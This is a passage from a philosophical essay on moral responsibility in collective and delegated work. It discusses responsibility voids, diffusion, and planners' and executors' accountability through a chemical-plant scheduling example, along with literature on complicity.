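For the converse, suppose a mechanism has no voids, and that Kim can guarantee a Yes at the first point on a given path where anyone can guarantee an outcome. If Kim could not also guarantee a No there, the decision could reach a Yes without Kim ever gaining that power. Nobody else would have it along the way, because Kim could still guarantee a Yes, and two people cannot guarantee opposite outcomes from the same point. Nobody had it earlier either, since this was the first point where anyone could guarantee an outcome. Nobody would then be responsible for the Yes, which contradicts the assumption that there are no voids. Kim must therefore be able to guarantee a No as well, and is a dictator.

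This is less damaging to the coverage claim than it sounds, partly because a "dictator" can be a very minor figure. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If the three dress separately and choose different colours, the judges disqualify them and nobody is responsible. If Ann dresses last and knows what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she is responsible if the team is disqualified. She is then a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, only because she dressed last and knew the men's colours.

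The theorem also requires somebody to be responsible for each outcome, but the coverage claim applies only to wrongful ones. If launching is wrong and holding back is not, the two-key system satisfies the coverage claim without a dictator. It is enough that somebody on each path to the harm could have prevented it, and a safety rule often gives several people that power.

Responsibility voids are more likely when preventing a harm takes more than one person. Jiang and Naumov's example is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both support a petition or the execution goes ahead. Suppose neither supports it and DNA evidence later shows the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible. This holds even if one of them decides first.

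Most people would say both are to blame, and I think they would be right. Each did something that was enough by itself to ensure the execution. Logicians call this "seeing to it" that something happens, and Jiang and Naumov accept that the board and the governor are both responsible for the death in this sense. Braham and van Hees's account seems to give the same verdict, since supporting the petition would have made each less likely to contribute to the death. So this void comes from holding people responsible only if they could have guaranteed a different outcome. Similarly, if the three professors on the dean's committee vote unanimously to do something terrible, none of them is responsible on Naumov and Tao's definition, but they could be on Braham and van Hees's.

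The result also depends on there being only two outcomes. Naumov and Tao show that with a third, such as "Maybe", a mechanism can have no voids and no dictator. Suppose one person removes one of three options and a second person chooses between the other two. The second person could always have chosen differently, and so is responsible for whatever happens, but is not a dictator because they cannot bring back the option the first person removed.

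### Different people for different features

With three or more outcomes, people can also be responsible for different features of the same result, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. They imagine an economics department choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben.

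The member who voted for Alice contributed to the tie, and so to Ben's appointment. That member is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made this less likely. But they are not responsible for the department hiring a man, because they voted for the only woman. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

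Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never produces a void and never fragments responsibility, then it has a dictator, who can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. Any procedure without a dictator must therefore allow voids or fragmentation. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation, because voids could let managers escape blame for disasters such as Bhopal. Their earlier work played down voids as rare, but they now find this argument convincing only for committees. Elsewhere, failures of coordination can do serious harm, as in a case they cite from India, where such a failure helps to keep sharecroppers poor.

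The theorem shows only that a void or a fragmented result is possible under every such procedure. Many actual decisions will have neither. It also assumes that almost any feature of an outcome is relevant, though Braham and van Hees say their proof does not need all of these features.

Fragmentation makes it harder to compare people's blame. Someone who objects to Ben's appointment would have to decide whether hiring another man is worse than hiring another theorist before saying which member did more wrong. People can also easily think responsibility has been fully assigned when it hasn't, because someone is responsible for each visible feature of the result. When the draining and servicing departments pick the same Tuesday night by chance, one is responsible for draining that night and the other for servicing that night, but nobody is responsible for the clash.

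### Too many people to blame

Sometimes the difficulty is that several people are responsible for the same outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses the American veto as an example. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure, and each can blame the other.

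Naumov and Tao prove that when people take turns and see every earlier move, only an elected dictatorship can rule out such diffusion. With just two people, ruling it out requires one of them to be a dictator from the start. A dictator does not always prevent diffusion, however. In the veto example, Congress is a dictator because it can override the veto, yet diffusion still occurs. Secret ballots avoid diffusion without a dictator, but the theorem does not cover them, and under the strict definition they avoid it by leaving nobody responsible.

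Diffusion may encourage people to leave a problem to each other, but it also means that more than one person could have prevented the harm, so it isn't obviously a fault. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat it as a safeguard. They define a mechanism as having *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one careless or malicious agent cannot cause the harm unless another also fails to prevent it. They prove that if any division of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, so does some division among just *k* agents.

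### Rearranging the decisions

Whether anyone is responsible for an outcome can depend on who controls which decisions. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes beside it, and the fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. The factories choose one after another. If the first two choose the two lakes beside the third, fish will die whichever lake the third chooses. Nobody is responsible for the dead fish, because no factory could have guaranteed a safe result.

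If one company runs the second and third factories, it can always send their waste to the two lakes that the first factory did not use, so it is responsible whenever fish die. If one company runs the first and second factories instead, fish can still die without anyone being responsible. The company can send its waste to two different lakes, but it cannot stop the third factory from choosing one of them.

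Finding such voids in a real organisation could be hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that, when a short formula describes the mechanism, deciding whether it is free of voids is Π₃-complete, so no known method solves the problem efficiently. Mohsen and Naumov give an efficient method for finding an arrangement with *k*-oversight, but it needs a complete map of the possible decisions, which may be enormous.

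When no individual is responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be responsible for that void. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give the example of a paper that a conference fails to review. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, no reviewer is responsible for the failure, but the chair is responsible for the void. They call this second-order responsibility. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there may be a second-order void too, and one can ask who is responsible for that.

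They prove that these questions come to an end when *n* people each act once, in a fixed order and with full knowledge of the earlier moves. Someone is then responsible, at the *n*th order or below, for any bad outcome. This weak version of the coverage claim holds even where the ordinary version fails.

In one example, two factories each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in a river. If the first factory dumps its pollutant, it is not counterfactually responsible for the deaths, because the second factory could have killed the fish anyway. It is responsible only at the second order, because if it had held back, the second factory would have been responsible for any deaths. That seems a roundabout way to blame a factory that released enough pollutant to kill the fish.

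### The schedule again

Under the strict definition, A and B are both responsible for polluting the river at the chemical plant if they could have refused their jobs, because either refusal would have kept the river clean. This holds even though both jobs looked harmless.

Naumov and Tao also consider people with incomplete information. In their example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws without knowing which is which. Bob could have drawn the other straw, but blaming him for not doing so would be unfair. They therefore count a person as responsible only if that person knew how to prevent the outcome. With this change, their theorem no longer holds exactly. A dictator who knows how to bring about either outcome is still enough to prevent a void, but there can also be no void when the dictators on some paths know how to bring about only one.

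This version does not excuse A, however. Although A did not know whether the unit was running, refusing to drain would have kept the river clean either way. A seems excusable because nothing suggested there was any harm to prevent that night. The model cannot represent this excuse, because it assumes that everyone knows the whole tree, including which combinations of actions poison the river.

P's position depends on what A and B are free to do. Suppose that P must schedule both jobs but could have put them on different nights, and that A and B each act without knowing what the other has chosen. The strict definition then gives these results:

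| What A and B may do | Who is responsible for the poisoned river |
|---|---|
| Only follow the schedule | P |
| Follow the schedule or refuse the job | P, A and B |
| Follow the schedule, refuse the job or move it to another night | A and B |
| Follow the schedule or move the job to another night, but not refuse it | Nobody |

When A and B can only follow the schedule, P is like the dean, and when they can also refuse, all three are like the people who launch the missile. Once A and B can move their jobs, P is no longer responsible, because even a safe schedule would not have guaranteed a clean river. A and B might have changed it and clashed anyway.

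These last two results are hard to accept if P chose the night in order to poison the river. P would escape responsibility because of changes that A and B were free to make but never considered making. Braham and van Hees's account avoids this, since A and B did follow the schedule, and P could have made a clash much less likely by choosing separate nights.

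## Why assigning a subtask does not discharge the planner

P finished the schedule days before A opens the valve and has been at home for hours by then. A and B accepted the schedule, and each job now belongs to someone other than P. Several things still connect P to what happens to the river, although P could argue that handing over a job also hands over the accountability for it. Not all of these connections hold for every planner.

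### What connects a planner with the outcome

P chose how to divide the work. A and B could decide whether to turn up, but P scheduled them for the same night, and people generally answer for what they decide. Choosing a night is a more remote cause of a poisoned river than opening a valve, but that is a poor excuse for P, because we expect schedulers to avoid clashes. A harm has many causes, and Thompson, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that which ones are worth singling out depends partly on what we expect of the people involved. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig but still count as one of its most important causes, if the executive neglected a duty.

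P could also have known how the two jobs would combine, because planners are often the only people who see the whole plan. In *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (2021), Erin Miller imagines a dozen pilots who bomb a military stronghold in an enemy town. The planners of the raid expect each plane to carry a third of a full load, which would do just enough damage. Because of a typing error, every plane takes off with a full load. The pilots drop everything, as ordered, and thousands of civilians die. No pilot could tell from one plane's load that the total was three times what was planned, but anyone who compared the plan with the loading orders could have. Planners often know less about each part than the people who do it, so P may not know that servicing means switching the unit off. That gives P a reason to ask B, which takes a minute.

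Many planners choose who does the work, and they answer for choosing someone unfit for it. After a bus crash, for example, Erin Miller would look beyond the driver to whoever should have required checks on driving records. But some planners don't choose who does the work. P may write only "draining" on the schedule and leave the personnel office to decide who is on shift. If A is untrained, the personnel office made the mistake by assigning A.

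Planners who can watch the work can catch mistakes, including their own. If P had walked past the treatment unit that evening and found it silent, P would have seen what was wrong with the schedule. But constant watching would cancel the benefit of dividing the work, and a planner with forty executors cannot watch them all. How often a planner should check depends on the possible harm, so it is reasonable to check a solvent tank more often than a stationery cupboard.

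A planner can often also call the work off after assigning it. P could have telephoned A at any time before the valve opened. The law of command responsibility relies on a similar power. Planners are not the only people who have it, since the foreman who read out the schedule could have telephoned too. A planner who was unconscious in hospital or had left the company could not have stopped the work, so any accountability would have to rest on other grounds.

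### Ways to plan badly

These connections explain why people can question P about the river. Whether P is also to blame depends on what P got wrong.

| The planner's fault | How it could happen at the plant |
|---|---|
| Combining harmless jobs into a harmful whole | P puts draining and servicing on the same night, on purpose or through carelessness |
| Giving a job to someone or something unfit for it | A manager leaves the scheduling to a program that cannot tell which jobs clash |
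| Leaving one worker without information that another has | P's schedule does not tell A that B will switch the unit off |
| Arranging no check | Nobody compares the two lines of the schedule, or reads the program's output, before the shift |
| Leaving nobody to put the parts together | The two departments pick their nights separately, and comparing them is nobody's job |

A P who wants to poison the river deliberately creates the clash, keeps A uninformed and leaves out the check, because the scheme needs all three. A careless P can leave the same three defects in the schedule without noticing any of them. Fixing any one of them would have saved the river. P could have moved one of the jobs, told A that the unit would be off, or asked the foreman to compare the two lines.

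When the departments choose separately, there is no P to blame for the schedule, but somebody set up two departments that share a treatment unit and gave nobody the job of comparing their plans. That person divided the work and is therefore a planner too. A manager who leaves the scheduling to a program has also assigned a task, and choosing a program for it is much like choosing a worker. Faults in how work is divided or assigned can matter more than a single clash, because a missing check can let new clashes through every month.

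### Delegating a review

Royakkers and colleagues, whose notation for task allocations describes the plant's schedule, also developed a small logic of delegation. It connects the roles in an organisation by three relations:

- *Power(r, s)* means that whoever plays role *r* can delegate goals to whoever plays role *s*.
- *Coordination(r, s)* means that whoever plays *s* has access to the information available to whoever plays *r*.
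- *Control(r, s)* means that whoever plays *r* is responsible for whoever plays *s*.

Each relation gives one kind of action its effect. Under power, delegation creates a duty. If *i* plays *r* and *j* plays *s*, then `[i : delegate(j, φ)] O(j : achieve(φ))`, meaning that after *i* delegates the goal φ to *j*, *j* ought to achieve it. Under coordination, someone who has checked a fact ought to pass it on, and whoever hears it then knows it. Under control, a superior who checks on a subordinate and finds the job undone acquires a duty to get it done.

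The paper also defines five kinds of responsibility. People are causally responsible if their action or inaction makes a goal impossible or harder to reach. They have task-based responsibility for whatever the allocation assigns to their role, and social responsibility if that task then becomes impossible or harder to achieve. They have coordinational responsibility for giving others the information they need to do their tasks, and failure-based responsibility for monitoring the people they control.

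The editorial board of a journal shows how these fit together. The board wants to notify authors of its decisions by a deadline, and can do so only after its members have reviewed the papers. In the version described earlier, the chairman forgets to tell a member that the reviews are due within a week, and the member does not write them. The chairman had a duty to pass on the deadline because the chairman has a coordination link to the member, the member cannot do the task on time without knowing the deadline, and the chairman can find out what it is. The chairman may therefore be causally responsible for the delay. The member still has task-based responsibility for the reviews, but is not to blame because the member had no way of knowing that they were urgent.

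Now suppose that the chairman remembers, and the member passes one of the papers to a doctoral student over whom the member has power. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The allocation assigns the review to the member's role, so the member has task-based responsibility for it.
2. The member delegates the review to the student.
3. Because the member has power over the student, the student now ought to write it.
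4. Delegating has not changed the allocation, which still assigns the review to the member's role.
5. So the member still has task-based responsibility for the review.

If the student never writes the review, the student is causally responsible for the failure, but the board will blame the member, whom it appointed. If the chairman controls the member and asks about the review on Friday, the chairman also acquires a duty to get it done, perhaps by writing it over the weekend. All three then have duties concerning the same review, and none cancels another.

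The conclusion that a delegator remains responsible follows almost directly from the definition of task-based responsibility. Royakkers and colleagues could have let delegation change the allocation, and then the member would have been free of the review as soon as the student accepted it. So the logic shows only that it is consistent for a delegator to remain responsible. The better reason for accepting the conclusion is practical. If passing on a task got rid of it, anyone with a subordinate could escape any unwelcome duty, and the board could never rely on having an expert answer for a review.

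P still has no task-based responsibility for anything on the schedule, because it assigns draining to A's role and servicing to B's but does not list writing the schedule as a task. Royakkers and colleagues call making the plan, allocating people to its parts and preparing for its failure "meta actions". These actions also need coordination, as does that coordination itself, so the paper leaves out most of these layers to avoid an infinite regress.

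The definition of a task allocation also rules out P's mistake. A list of subtasks is an allocation for a task only if carrying out the list achieves the task. Suppose the plant's task is to empty the tank and service the unit while keeping the river clean. Draining and servicing at the same time does not achieve this, so P's schedule is not an allocation for that task. Because an allocation in this logic always succeeds when everyone does their part, the logic can explain why a member who delegates a review still answers for it, but not why someone who writes a bad plan answers for the plan.

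### Looking after the rules

David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman discuss a related difficulty in "Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy" (Michigan Law Review, 1992). People in a large organisation may not know how subordinates will carry out their orders, what their superiors are doing, or what their own work will lead to, so each may lack the knowledge that blame usually requires. Luban, Strudler and Wasserman argue that they still have a duty to try to find out what is happening and to report possible problems to their superiors. Ignorance would then be a weak excuse for someone who never tried.

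This duty seems strongest for planners, because dividing a job also divides what people know about it. A and B each knew half of what would happen that night because P had given each of them half of the work. To discover the clash, A would have had to suspect one and then work out whom to ask, while P only had to compare two lines.

Erin Miller's idea of caretaker responsibility gives a more general reason for holding planners accountable. It starts from the claim that how much care people owe others depends on how dangerous they themselves are and how well placed they are to prevent harm. Someone with a deadly infectious disease must take precautions that other people need not. A dermatologist who notices a deadly growth on a fellow passenger's skin may have a duty to mention it, even if an untrained passenger who suspected the same thing would not.

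Working in a group can increase both the danger people pose and their power to prevent it. But a group, like a small child or a fierce dog, cannot take care to avoid harm, so somebody has to do it on the group's behalf. Erin Miller assigns this duty to the members with enough knowledge and authority to shape the group's rules. They must do what we can reasonably expect of people in their position to make the group's actions safe.

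In Erin Miller's main example, a car company considers a cheaper ignition switch. One engineer says it is unsafe, a second thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote on a single recommendation, which the senior engineer writes up. The board, which must defer to the executive who presents the report, approves the switch nine votes to one. The board later triples production of the car without hearing about employees' growing doubts, and six drivers die.

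It is hard to find anyone here who decided to sell that many cars with a dangerous switch. The engineers voted only on whether the switch was safe, and the board saw only their report. But somebody designed a procedure that let three people settle the question by majority vote, hid their disagreement, allowed no appeal and separated decisions about safety from decisions about how many cars to sell. Erin Miller holds the people who designed this procedure responsible, along with those who knowingly kept it in place.

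Caretaker responsibility does not depend on anybody's list of tasks, so it fills a gap in the logic of delegation. P answers for the schedule because P had the authority to arrange the two jobs and could have known what they would do together. Caretaker responsibility also bears on the two departments that pick the same night by chance. Erin Miller discusses sunbathers who watch a swimmer drown when they could have formed a human chain. Even if all of them were ready to join a chain, they had a further duty to try to organise one, because each could have influenced the others. Similarly, the head of either department could have asked the other which night they had chosen, and may be to blame for not asking, though not for the choice of night.

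This does not prove the coverage claim, that there is always somebody to blame. Erin Miller defends the individualist answer for most cases of this kind, but not all. An accident can reveal a weakness that nobody had reason to suspect, even if the people who designed the procedure did everything we could reasonably expect of them. Caretakers also need real authority, so a trainee whose manager dictates the schedule line by line hardly counts as one.

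### Someone else's free choice

A planner might accept all this and still object that the executors acted freely. Under the autonomy doctrine in Anglo-American criminal law, one person's free and intentional act breaks the connection between an earlier person's act and the resulting harm. Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that morality has no such rule, though the law may have its own reasons for one.

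The argument returns to Stringer, who either shoots Mouzone himself or brings about his death through Omar. Blomberg makes the two cases as alike as possible. The shot has an 80% chance of killing Mouzone, and so does telling Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved. Omar could resist the desire for revenge but chooses not to. Blomberg reasons roughly as follows:

1. People directly control only their own decisions and bodily movements.
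2. They can also be responsible for what those movements cause, if it comes about in the way they intended and foresaw.
3. In one case Stringer moves a finger, and in the other he moves his lips and tongue.
4. In both cases he intends Mouzone's death, foresees it equally well and causes it in the way he expected.
5. So he is equally responsible for the killing in both cases.

A defender of the autonomy doctrine will say that the killing was up to Omar. Blomberg can agree, since Omar is presumably fully blameworthy too. But if Stringer pulled a trigger himself, he would no longer directly control the bullet either, and nobody thinks this would excuse him. The disagreement is about whether a free decision differs from the flight of a bullet in a way that matters here.

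It is easier to hold P responsible than Stringer. Some philosophers think people answer for another's free act only under stricter conditions. David Atenasio requires them to have authorised the other person to act on their behalf, and Eric Wiland thinks they can be responsible if the other takes direction from them. Stringer did not authorise or direct Omar, but A drained the solvent because P had instructed A to in the schedule. A and B also made no choice that could relieve P of responsibility for the poisoning. They freely opened a valve and turned off a switch, but they did not freely poison a river, because they did not know they were doing so.

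Blomberg's argument is mainly about people who intend the harm. But Blomberg also finds it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is responsible for it, though less than fully blameworthy. This description fits a careless planner.

Saba Bazargan-Forward attributes a further kind of accountability to planners, which *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024) examines. An Olympic athlete, Contender, hires Goon to maim a rival. They agree that Contender will do the thinking and Goon will carry out the conclusion. To learn why she was attacked, the rival has to look past Goon to Contender. Bazargan-Forward concludes that Contender is accountable for the purpose of the assault, even if Goon doesn't know it. An inquiry at the plant would have to look past A in much the same way, because A can explain the choice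 of night only by saying that it was on the schedule.

If Goon forgot the agreement and maimed the same woman because she had insulted him in the street, Bazargan-Forward would still hold Contender accountable for the purpose of the assault, since Goon did what he had promised. Blomberg would not, because Contender's reasons played no part in what Goon did. Blomberg seems right. If neither A nor B had read the schedule, and both came in that night out of habit, a malicious P would be to blame for trying to poison the river, but P's plan would not explain the poisoning.

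Blomberg also doubts that planners can change the purpose of work already under way just by changing their minds. Suppose someone throws a stone at a neighbour's window out of spite and, while it is in the air, notices a fire in the kitchen. The thrower now wants the stone to warn the neighbour, but that wish does not make it an alarm. Likewise, P's remorse at midnight does not help the river unless P telephones A.

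### What a planner cannot know

No planner can know every detail of forty jobs, but under Thompson's standard, they have to foresee only the kind of mistake, not the particular one. Erin Miller points out that the duty to foresee harm has limits. If the wind blows someone's hat into the face of a cyclist, who then crashes, we do not blame the owner for wearing it.

Those limits change when one decision applies many times. A driver who buys a replacement part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer that fits a million of them should expect about one such failure. If the parts fail independently, the chance of at least one dangerous failure is about 63%. A person planning for a large organisation therefore has to consider possibilities that would be too unlikely to worry about at home.

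The bombing raid went wrong through a series of unlikely events. The officer who should have caught the typing error suddenly fell ill, fog kept the pilots from seeing how much they had destroyed, and the enemy jammed their radios. Perhaps nobody could have predicted all of this, but if only one officer checked the loading orders, the check would fail whenever that officer was ill, and people often fall ill. Erin Miller adds that the standard rises with experience. The first air crash from an unexpected combination of causes may be excusable, but if a second aircraft crashes for the same reason, even at a different airline, somebody has probably been careless.

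Planners also sometimes prefer not to know how a subtask is done. Simon's *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity* finds that in scandals from Watergate to Enron, people, especially lawyers, tried to limit their responsibility through deliberate ignorance and calculated ambiguity. A manager who tells P to "sort it out" and does not want to hear how has little basis for complaining later that nobody mentioned the clash.

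### The planner's own superior

P may reply that scheduling was also an assigned task, and that the manager who assigned it should answer for the river. By the logic of delegation, both P and the manager have something to answer for. The manager's instruction gave P a duty to write the schedule, but if scheduling was originally the manager's task, assigning it to P did not remove the manager's responsibility for it.

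Some superiors are still more to blame than others. Skerker (2013), in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, suggests that superiors may share responsibility for what subordinates do when their own distinctive orders created the conditions for it. A manager who insisted that P fit all the month's maintenance into Tuesday night did a great deal to cause a clash, while one who only asked P to schedule it did little. The foreman who read the schedule aloud added nothing to it, and so would not share P's responsibility on this ground.

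When a committee writes the schedule, the planner is harder to identify. Seumas Miller holds that even an outvoted member is jointly responsible for the result, because everyone who votes aims for the majority's choice to prevail. Skerker objects that a board member who argued and voted against a policy wanted her own policy to win. She accepted the vote only because fairness required it, and we should not blame people for doing what fairness requires. Skerker makes an exception when the result is so terrible that it outweighs the duty to respect the vote. A member who was outvoted over a budget therefore need not feel guilty, but one who knew that the schedule would poison a river should probably have done more than vote against it.

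Thompson points out that looking for the designers of an organisation can bring back the problem of many hands, because many people may have shaped a bad procedure over decades. Some have left, some knew about the defect but could not fix it, and others could have fixed it but did not know about it, though they usually should have known. To solve this, Thompson proposes that after a failure, an inquiry should separate structural defects from individual mistakes. The organisation should then appoint named people to monitor its structure and recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure.

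The overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and to know the organisation well. These requirements conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, although the new ones have more precisely defined duties.

Thompson does not think that a focus on preventing future failures is a reason to avoid naming anyone. The 9/11 Commission declined to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it made the report a poorer guide for future officials. At the plant, it would be sensible to appoint somebody to check next year's schedules, but the people downstream could still ask who wrote this year's.

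### Whether blaming planners excuses executors

P's responsibility for the river need not reduce A's and B's, though they may feel that it does. In Blomberg's sense, a person is fully blameworthy if they have no excuse and deserve blame in proportion to the harm they intended and foresaw. More than one person can meet this condition, so Stringer and Omar can both be fully blameworthy for one killing. Blomberg suggests that Stringer may even have committed an additional wrong by making Omar a murderer.

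Erin Miller likewise blames people at several levels of the car company. The blame that falls on the designers of the approval procedure does not excuse the senior engineer, who ignored colleagues' doubts about a matter of life and death, or the engineers who never raised their doubts outside the official channels. In another version of the story, one engineer repeatedly warns her superiors, writes to board members and publishes her concerns, and the company demotes her for it. She is blameless because she did all that anyone could reasonably ask, and she would be blameless even if the procedure had been good.

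A planner's fault excuses an executor only when it deprives the executor of something blame requires, such as knowledge or a reasonable alternative. A has an excuse because A did not know that the unit was off. A would have had the same excuse if a storm had cut the power to the unit without setting off an alarm, even though no planner would have been at fault.

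## What the person who does only one part answers for

When P is also accountable, how much A and B answer for depends mainly on what each knew about the other's work that night. An executor may have known the whole plan, had a chance to find out about it, or had no such chance.

### Knowing the whole plan

Suppose P wants to poison the river and tells A that the unit will be off, and A opens the valve anyway. A acted freely, contributed to the harm, knew what would happen and could have refused. A may cite P's order as an excuse, and the law has its own rules for that, but A still knew where the solvent would go.

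It is less clear whether A answers for poisoning the river or only for helping P to poison it. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) define complicity as a causal contribution to someone else's wrong. A person whose own act is part of the wrong is a co-principal, which is worse than being complicit, other things being equal. In a bank robbery, for example, the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals because they share the plan and carry out parts of it. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition program may contribute to harm that others do with it, but does not take part in that harm. Opening the valve is part of poisoning the river, so A is a co-principal if A adopts P's plan. A colleague who lent A the key to the valve, knowing what it was for, would be an accomplice.

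These labels do not determine who is more to blame. In one of Lepora and Goodin's cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman, and Jim does. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because the threat excuses Jim.

Lepora and Goodin grade an accomplice's blame by four factors: how bad the wrong was (*B*), how responsible the person is for contributing (*R*), how much they contributed (*C*), and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose (*S*). *R* depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, combines the factors in an equation:

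blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

If *R* is zero, so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit but not blameworthy. But *S* can be zero without removing the blame, so an accomplice at the plant is not excused by having no wish to harm the river and only wanting to finish the shift early.

Nobody has real numbers to put into this equation, but the equation helps show which excuses are complete and which only reduce blame. The contribution factor also gives some reasons to rank people. If A and B both know the plan, A's contribution is closer to the harm, and nobody can get the solvent back once it is in the river. B could have switched the unit back on at any time before A opened the valve. P has the largest planning role but is furthest from the harm.

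*Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2010) bases accountability on participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Kutz argues that anyone with this intention is accountable for the harm the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part made. In his example, this intention implicates each member of the crews that bombed Dresden.

Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes how Kutz uses this idea against people who disown the larger project. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably go into weapons. The Defense Department pays for the research. She says, "I only work in the lab," but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of what the Defense Department is trying to do. An A who knew the plan might similarly say, "I only drain the tanks."

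Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz's reply depends too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no conflict between their work and their opinion of it. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given their organisation's practices. This seems a better test for A. At this plant, draining solvent means draining it into a working treatment unit, so if A knows the unit is off, A cannot coherently describe the job as routine, however calm A feels.

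### A chance to find out

People are to blame for their ignorance when they should have known better. Lepora and Goodin therefore treat people as having the relevant knowledge if they "could and should have known". People have no duty to know what they could not have discovered, but they should have known anything they could have discovered that was worth the time and effort.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply this account of complicity to fertility clinics that sell "add-ons", extra treatments without enough evidence behind them. They consider a doctor wilfully ignorant if the doctor does not know that an add-on is ineffective but someone in that job reasonably should. The ignorance is not wilful if the manufacturer has hidden the negative results. "Wilful" is perhaps too strong, since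 a doctor may just never have got round to reading the research. It seems fair to blame that doctor less than one who avoids the research for fear of what they would find.

If a red lamp at the plant comes on whenever the unit is off, and A walks past without looking at it, A should have known the unit was off, and P's failure to mention the servicing is only a partial excuse. If there is no lamp but B's team switches the unit off every few weeks, A probably ought to telephone before draining, because a one-minute call could prevent damage that a river may take years to recover from. But if the unit has a reliable alarm that sounds when it stops, A can reasonably assume it is running when the alarm is silent.

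People sometimes have reason to ask even when nobody has told them anything definite. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as ordinary products. Kutz considers the engineer complicit even if sceptical about the company's aims. The engineer's suspicion is a reason to find out more. A has no comparable reason if the unit has always been running on draining nights.

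The failure to find out may also have happened much earlier. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman describes a doctor who misses a compulsory training session on the dangers of a drug and later harms patients with it. The doctor does not know what the drug will do when they give it, but they are responsible because they could have foreseen that skipping the session might lead to harm. If A had skipped the briefing on shutdowns, A would be in the same position, even if nothing looked wrong that night.

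### No chance to find out

In the original version of the case, neither A nor B had any sign that the jobs clashed. On Lepora and Goodin's account, they are not to blame at all, because *R* is zero even though their contributions were essential. The account applies even less when the two departments pick the same night by chance, because complicity requires contributing to somebody else's wrong, and neither draining nor servicing is a wrong.

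A and B may fare worse under Kutz's account. Both meant to help run the plant, and running it poisoned the river. They intentionally took part in "keeping the plant going" but not in "poisoning the river", so whether they are accountable depends on which description one uses. Kutz's engineer at least had some reason to believe the worse description.

A broad description would make too many people accountable. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* gives the example of Manu, who knows that his workmates want to play rugby in a park and clears some picnickers off the pitch by shouting, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. Because Manu does this to help the game, Kutz's principle seems to make the players accountable for what he did, although they did not ask him to do it. Lawford-Smith considers a one-way version, in which Manu is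 accountable for the game without the players being accountable for his actions. This would stop A from answering for everything B does on behalf of the plant, but it would still connect A with whatever the plant does.

That is easier to accept if accountability does not always mean blame. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the Dresden crews owe things like regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and there would be something wrong with a crewman who did not care what had happened just because he had not affected the number of deaths. A and B might owe the people downstream something similar, such as an honest account of what each did that night, even if neither is to blame. They also now know that the two jobs can clash, so A would have a much weaker excuse for opening the valve again without asking.

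### "It makes no difference"

People who do one part of a task often say that their part changed nothing. A and B cannot say this, because the river would have stayed clean if either of them had refused. The claim is more plausible when a thousand people each do a tiny part, but it can still be wrong. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe a candidate for a city council in Kentucky whose wife rang him ten minutes before the polls closed to say she had not had time to vote. He told her not to bother, and he and his opponent tied with 669 votes each.

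Jonathan Glover invented a case in which each person's part seems negligible. A hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, tie up the hundred villagers, and each eat one villager's lunch. As Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it, the bandits return a week later with some moral qualms and notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans. This time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have done no significant harm to anyone. But all 10,000 beans are gone, and the villagers are as hungry as the week before.

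Glover's answer is the Principle of Divisibility: when many tiny contributions add up to a definite harm, we should count each one as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains the principle with the same example. In the second raid, a hundred bandits took 10,000 beans, so each took 100, or one whole lunch, and did as much harm as in the first raid.

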